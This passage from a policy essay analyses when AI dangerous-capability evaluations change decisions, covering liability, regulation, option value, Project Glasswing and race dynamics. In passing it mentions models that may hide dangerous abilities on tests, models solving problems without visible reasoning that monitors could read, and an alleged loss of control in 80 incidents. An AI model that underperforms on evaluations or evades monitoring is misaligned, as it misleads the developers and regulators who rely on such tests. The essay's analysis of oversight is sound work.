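The developer prefers safeguards to an ordinary release if p is above 12.5%. Without the evaluation, p is 10%, so it still releases the model without them. With the evaluation, it adds them to the one model in five that is flagged. Society's expected loss falls to

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (2 + 0.3 × 20) = 5.6

This is the strongest case for the claim that evaluations need fine-grained options, because neither the evaluation nor the safeguards would help without the other. Adding the safeguards raises the evaluation's value to society from zero to 4.4 units, whereas adding the same safeguards reduced its value from four units to zero when the developer bore all the losses. This developer would lose so much by withholding a model, relative to its share of the harm, that no result from this evaluation would justify it. It would lose less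 by adding safeguards, which lowers its threshold for responding to a level that the evaluation can reach. Real developers are probably more like this one than like a developer that bears all the losses, since most victims of an epidemic or a large cyberattack would not be their customers or shareholders.

The effect depends on what share of the harm the developer bears. The table shows society's expected loss for different shares. The first two options are release and withholding, and the third is release with safeguards.

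| Developer's share of the harm | Two options, no evaluation | Two options, with evaluation | Three options, no evaluation | Three options, with evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 40% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 100% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

At a share of 5%, even the safeguards cost the developer more than it would gain from them. At 40%, with all three options, the evaluation makes society worse off, because the developer would add safeguards by default but drops them when a model passes. This saves the developer money but exposes everyone else to more harm. Good's proof that free information never lowers the expected payoff doesn't rule this out, because the developer sees the result but others also bear the consequences.

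The threshold also depends on the developer's share of the loss from withholding a model. If users bear half of that loss, the developer loses only five units by withholding, and its threshold falls from 50% to 25%. It would then withhold flagged models even though it bears only 20% of the harm and has no intermediate option.

### Liability and regulation with two options

Liability can make the evaluation useful without adding a response option, so the strict claim that evaluations are useful only when response options are fine-grained fails here too. A flagged model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, so a developer that can only release or withhold it will withhold it if liable for more than a third of the harm. Society's expected loss then falls from 10 units to 6, nearly as low as the 5.6 it reaches when a developer liable for 20% of the harm can add safeguards.

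In practice, courts may not be able to shift that much of the harm to the developer. They would have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is difficult if an attacker could have used a rival's model. The company also can't pay more than it has. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Compensation for an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage would take most of the company's value even if that valuation held, and it would probably collapse well before the company paid. In the example, a developer that could pay only 30 units would still release flagged models, however strict the law.

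Smaller incidents are easier to bring to court. According to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company lost control of its AI in 80 incidents, including a July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. Such cases could make developers more careful before a catastrophe happens, although they may involve a different kind of harm.

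A regulator could instead require the developer to withhold any model that the evaluation flags. This also reduces society's expected loss to six units, however much the developer could pay. But the regulator has to choose the probability at which the rule applies, which reopens the dispute over forecasts, and the developer has a reason to look for an evaluation that its model will pass. If the regulator knew that safeguards were this cheap and effective, it would do better to require them on every release, which would reduce the expected loss to four units without this evaluation. Some proposals still include blunt responses. For example, a package that California unveiled in November includes emergency shutdowns as well as independent monitors at AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues.

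Regulators may also have to require the evaluation itself. In the three-option example where the developer bears 20% of the harm, the evaluation is worth 4.4 units to society but only 0.56 to the developer, so the developer would pay no more than 0.56 for it. Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate severe risks. EU law also requires such demands to be proportionate, so a regulator can't require a test whose burden clearly outweighs its benefit.

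Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying. For cyber risk, a regulator could begin with a test that points the model to the flawed code. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. If the model succeeds, the regulator could require more realistic and costly tests. Mougan and colleagues judge whether a test is informative enough by its realism, sensitivity, specificity and rigor. These criteria don't cover what the developer or regulator could do with the result, so a test could meet all four and still not affect the release.

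## The value of evaluations beyond the release decision

An evaluation that has no effect on a release can still affect what safety engineers, software maintainers and legislators do. The argument that evaluations need fine-grained options starts from the premise that an evaluation is useful only if some possible result would change what someone does. If "someone" means only the person deciding on the release, the premise is false, because other people also act on results. If it means anyone, the premise is plausible, but the next step, that few results would change anything when options are coarse, is much harder to defend, because a developer may have only two options for a model while the people who protect hospital networks against it have dozens.

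### Early warning

Google DeepMind designs its evaluations to trigger some time before a model can do serious harm, as Phuong explained in *Dangerous Capability Evals* (2024). When one triggers, the company has committed to adding protections against misuse or theft. The result therefore affects when the company's engineers start that work, whatever it later decides about release.

A pass-or-fail test gives little warning, because a model may fail every time until shortly before it becomes dangerous. Phuong's team was trying to measure how much help a model needs to finish a task it can't yet do alone. In one method, a person picks the best of several suggestions from the model. Picking one of eight counts as three bits of help, because 2³ is 8. If the total help needed falls fairly smoothly from one model to the next, the team can use the trend to estimate when models will need none.

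An evaluation result that would be valuable early can be worthless if it comes late. Suppose, as in the release example, that releasing a dangerous model loses 100 units and withholding any model loses 10. Using safeguards would lose two units and remove 80% of the harm, but nobody has built them yet, and building them would lose another three. The prior probability of danger is 5%, and an evaluation will move it to either zero or 10%, with equal probability.

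If the result comes too late to build the safeguards, the developer loses nothing at zero, and at 10% it loses 10 units whether it releases or withholds. The average loss is five units, the same as if it had released the model without an evaluation, so the result is worth nothing. If the result comes in time, the developer builds the safeguards at 10% and expects to lose seven units instead of 10. The average loss falls to 3.5 units, so the early result is worth 1.5 units.

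In both cases the developer starts with only two ways to handle the model, and the early result is useful because it helps the developer decide whether to create a third. Evaluations can therefore lead to finer-grained options as well as depend on them. A defender of the original claim could reply that building safeguards was an option all along, but then the claim means little more than that someone must have time to act on the result.

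Anthropic was in a similar position in spring 2026, after tests of Mythos Preview led it to withhold the model from the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, stated that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models. Eighteen days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with new classifiers as safeguards. It must have started work on the classifiers well before May, but in April it could choose only between vetted access and a public release it considered unsafe.

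### Option value

Economists have studied a closely related problem, whether to take an irreversible step now or wait for better information. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, consider a planner who can develop a piece of wild land now or later but can never restore it. By the second period, the planner may have learned what the land would be worth if left wild. The option value is the gain from being able to learn this, provided that the planner has not already developed the land:

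option value = V̂(0) − V*(0)

V̂(0) is the expected value of leaving the land alone in the first period if the information will arrive before the second, and V*(0) is the expected value of doing so if it will not.

Fisher and Hanemann's partly hypothetical example is a wild relative of maize that researchers found in the mountains of western Mexico. Unlike maize, it grows back every year, so it might lead to a cheaper crop. They put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.1 billion, against less than $0.8 billion for preserving it. The option value was still $0.33 billion, so the planner should develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

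Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. Suppose the developer puts the probability of danger at 5% and can wait three months at a cost of one unit. Its expected losses are:

- Publish now: 5
- Wait, with no new evidence: 1 + 5 = 6
- Wait for a perfect evaluation: 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5

The option value is the difference between the two kinds of waiting, 4.5 units. The value of information is only 3.5 units, because a developer that expected no new evidence would publish now and lose five. Fisher and Hanemann show that the option value is always at least as large as the value of information. A large option value is not enough to justify waiting. If delay itself caused a loss of six units instead of one, the developer should publish immediately and the evaluation would be worth nothing, but the option value would still be 4.5 units. In finance, as Traeger explains in *What's the Option?*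 (2013), "option value" means the net gain from being able to postpone, which is 3.5 units in the first case and zero in the second.

These results assume an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of his conclusions about option value need modification when the planner can choose any level of development. The prospect of learning can only favour waiting when the choice is all-or-nothing, but when the planner can commit partly, economists have found cases in which someone who expects to learn more should take a larger first step. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that such exceptions are unusual and probably unimportant in practice. A developer with many possible levels of access would therefore still usually have reason to start cautiously if a good evaluation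 is coming, but it could grant partial access instead of publishing everything or nothing.

Sometimes the only way to get information is to take the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of offshore oil, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to be worth extracting. This strengthens the case for some development, though a few wells may be enough. AI developers face a similar problem when testing safeguards, because a public release exposes the safeguards to many more attackers than a test can. But a developer can find out whether a model writes working exploits without releasing it to anyone. A capability evaluation therefore removes one reason for an early release.

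### Notice to defenders

Defenders can act on an evaluation result even when nobody can change the release. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people who discover a dangerous ability report it to a coordinator in the US government, who would pass important reports to the agencies and companies able to respond. They would learn of the ability before the public did. In one scenario, an open-source biological design tool becomes better at designing pathogens. No one can recall the tool, but governments can track its progress and gradually prepare countermeasures.

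Project Glasswing, the restricted release that followed the tests of Mythos Preview, shows how much defenders can do with early notice and where they run into difficulty. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of such projects, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings of all severities by 2 November. Anthropic's public register listed 7,349 of them, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that had been withdrawn. Only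 217 were marked as fixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

The register understates the benefits because it leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Maintainers may also fix flaws without announcing it. Outsiders cannot easily check the total, and the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised Anthropic for withholding details (Schneier, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

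Even so, the low count fits the finding that a company with no capacity for repairs gains nothing from learning about more faults. Another thousand reports would do little for a volunteer who already has hundreds to check. Money for maintainers, or reports that come with a tested fix, would make finding the same faults more useful. These are also finer response options, but they belong to the defenders and are separate from how Anthropic releases its models.

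Advance warning can also help attackers. Maintainers usually keep a flaw secret until they have a fix. But Madhavapeddy (2026), who has dealt with several recent security problems in open-source software, reports that AI agents can now build an attack from a rumour that a bug exists. In such cases a warning may do more harm than good unless the fix follows almost immediately. Faster patching would solve this problem, whereas restricting one model would solve it only if attackers had no other model that could do the same.

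### Evidence for legislators, the public and researchers

Evaluation results may also persuade a legislator to vote for a testing law, or a voter to demand one. These effects are harder to predict than a software fix. In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, Ngo (2024) worried that people were building evaluations without any particular effect in mind. He judged a proposed evaluation by whether researchers can measure the ability rigorously, whether the test registers progress over a wide range, whether the ability is clearly worrying, and whether the results would motivate useful responses. He argued that if nobody knows what a test should lead people to do, working that out is often more valuable than building the test. He expected model releases, demonstrations and warning shots (smaller incidents that alert people to a larger danger) to drive action more than evaluations.

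Commenters on Guthmann (2026), *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, asked whether anyone would act on a worrying evaluation result. One of them, Michael Dickens, pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had released models even after finding that the models might have crossed biological danger thresholds. But both companies added safeguards in response, so the evaluations did change their behaviour, unless only withholding a model counts as a change.

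Ngo's test of usefulness is also stricter than step 1 of the argument. Step 1 requires only that some result would change what someone does, while Ngo wants the designer to know in advance who would act and how. Ngo's test is sensible for choosing which evaluation to build, but it is less suited to judging evaluations afterwards, because people sometimes find uses the designer did not plan.

A single score may not change a release, but a series of scores can help a laboratory decide which research to staff. Phuong reported that Gemini's results on most of DeepMind's tests rose by 10% to 20% within two or three months, and that a few weeks spent trying to draw out more ability added about another 30%. She concluded that the company needed harder tests and clear thresholds for action. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can solve long mathematics problems without writing out their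 reasoning, which gives researchers a reason to develop monitoring that doesn't rely on reading it.

A test with a single pass mark is a poor choice for this purpose because it is informative only around the time models reach that mark. Ngo therefore prefers tests that can measure improvements of several orders of magnitude. A research director can move two people or twenty to a problem, so even a small change in the trend may be worth acting on.

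### Do evaluation regimes do harm?

In 2026, some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) argued that evaluating models before release is harmful. They said that it makes sense only under laws that stop companies from deploying dangerous systems, and that it takes people and money away from the effort to pass such laws. They also objected that it lets companies continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, when companies should first have to show that their work is safe. They added that outside evaluators depend on the companies for access to models, which gives them a reason to keep quiet.

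Defenders of evaluations reply that the European Union, California, New York and South Korea have passed laws on advanced AI, and that evaluators helped bring about some of them. They also argue that legislators can more easily require outside tests if there are already organisations that know how to run them. They say the public already bears the burden of proof wherever AI is unregulated. They compare AI with medicines, since the US government began to require proof that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe, only in 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public scandal.

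The campaigners' claim that no outside finding had ever blocked a model is out of date. The US government's order against Fable 5 in June followed a report by researchers at Amazon, although it did not rest on formal testing. Their point about access is stronger, and even some defenders accept it. A legal right of access might make evaluators independent, but giving developers more response options would not.

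Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, supports evaluations but thinks they can undermine themselves. Evaluators publish an alarming result without recommending anything, the company releases the model, and no disaster follows. After this has happened several times, sceptics can cite it as a reason to ignore the next result, which may be more serious. Leicht suggests that evaluators make a recommendation with each evaluation, on a scale from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and state whether they are worried about the present model or about where the technology is heading.

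More fine-grained response options would prevent this particular harm, as long as companies sometimes followed the recommendations. An evaluator that can only say "dangerous" or "safe" will either raise false alarms or miss the early signs, while one that can recommend closer monitoring can ask for a proportionate response. The campaigners would probably not be satisfied, because they want a blunt response.

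### When information is worth less than nothing

Information that takes no money or effort to get cannot lower the expected payoff of someone who decides alone, updates correctly and then picks the best option. When AI models are evaluated, at least one of these conditions often doesn't hold.

Rivals may react to what they learn. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build a powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the more the teams know about one another's capabilities, the greater the danger.

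Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this depends on how decisive a small lead is. In their model, two states each choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and the winner's technology causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Safety slows a state down, so its performance k is its research capability minus s. The first state wins with probability

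e^(m × k₁) / [e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by half a unit, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% when m is 1, but to 99% when m is 10.

Publishing both states' capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so the race is usually safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues' result is more pessimistic partly because they assumed the most decisive race possible, in which the best performer always wins.

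Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where the unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one but increased the risk of losing their gains. Players tended to make the unsafe choice more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just made it. This finding was exploratory, and neither of the preregistered hypotheses was supported. Because every player could see how the race stood, the experiment can't show whether hiding that information would have made them more careful.

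Finer-grained responses would help in a race only if they reduced the delay that safety measures cause. Under competitive pressure, a developer would find it easier to keep a classifier that delays a release by a week than a rule that delays it by six months. A wider choice of restrictions would not change the incentive to skip them if they all caused the same delay.

Publishing results can also speed up competitors directly. Dickens, in the discussion of Guthmann's post, considers this the biggest drawback of benchmarks, because they make progress more visible, which attracts investment, and help companies learn how to build more powerful systems. Leicht adds that frightening results can serve as advertising, because a model that is dangerous at hacking is evidently good at programming. Nobody in either discussion estimates the size of these effects. Developers would not reduce them by having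 more ways to release a model, but might by having more ways to share results. Under the scheme that O'Brien and colleagues propose, defenders would learn of a dangerous ability before the public did, which would at least delay the effect on investors. The scheme would do less to avoid helping competitors, because it is meant to inform leading AI developers too.

False reassurance can do harm even when the developer has no rival. The original evaluation in the release example misses 40% of dangerous models. If the prior probability of danger is 40%, a model that passes still has a 24% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should withhold it and lose 10 units. If the developer instead treats a pass as proof of safety and releases the model, its average loss across all results is 19.3 units, which is 9.3 more than it would have lost without the evaluation.

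Adding the option of safeguards does not help this developer, because it would see no need for them after a model passes. But a rule could help if it requires safeguards for the release of any model that passes and keeps any model that fails inside the company. Under that rule, the average loss is just under eight units, even though the developer still trusts the test too much.

Information can also harm a decision-maker who has no single probability in mind. Some decision theorists represent deep uncertainty by a set of probabilities, and one cautious rule is to judge each option by whichever probability in the set makes it look worst. Suppose a developer that follows this rule is confident that the probability of danger is exactly 6%. It can only release or withhold the model, so it releases, with an expected loss of six units. It then runs a free test that half of all safe models pass.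 Some dangerous models may hide their abilities, so for all the developer knows, the share of dangerous models that pass could be anything from none to all.

If the model passes, the worst case is that every dangerous model passes, and the probability of danger is then

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5) = 11.3%

If the model fails, the worst case is that every dangerous model fails, which also gives 11.3%. The developer's threshold is 10%, so it withholds the model whatever the result and loses 10 units. It would have accepted a loss of up to four units to avoid seeing the result. The two worst cases cannot both be true, but the developer considers only one at a time.

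With safeguards available, this developer would use them both before and after the test, so the result would do no harm. But the same problem appears at the new threshold between release and safeguards. At a prior of exactly 2%, the developer would release the model without a test. After either result, its worst-case probability would be 3.9%, and it would add safeguards, raising its expected loss from 2 units to 2.4. The finer option therefore reduces the harm from 4 units to 0.4 and moves it to a different prior. The developer could remove the problem by measuring how often the test detects dangerous abilities in models known to have them, or by deciding before the test what it will do after each result and keeping to that plan.
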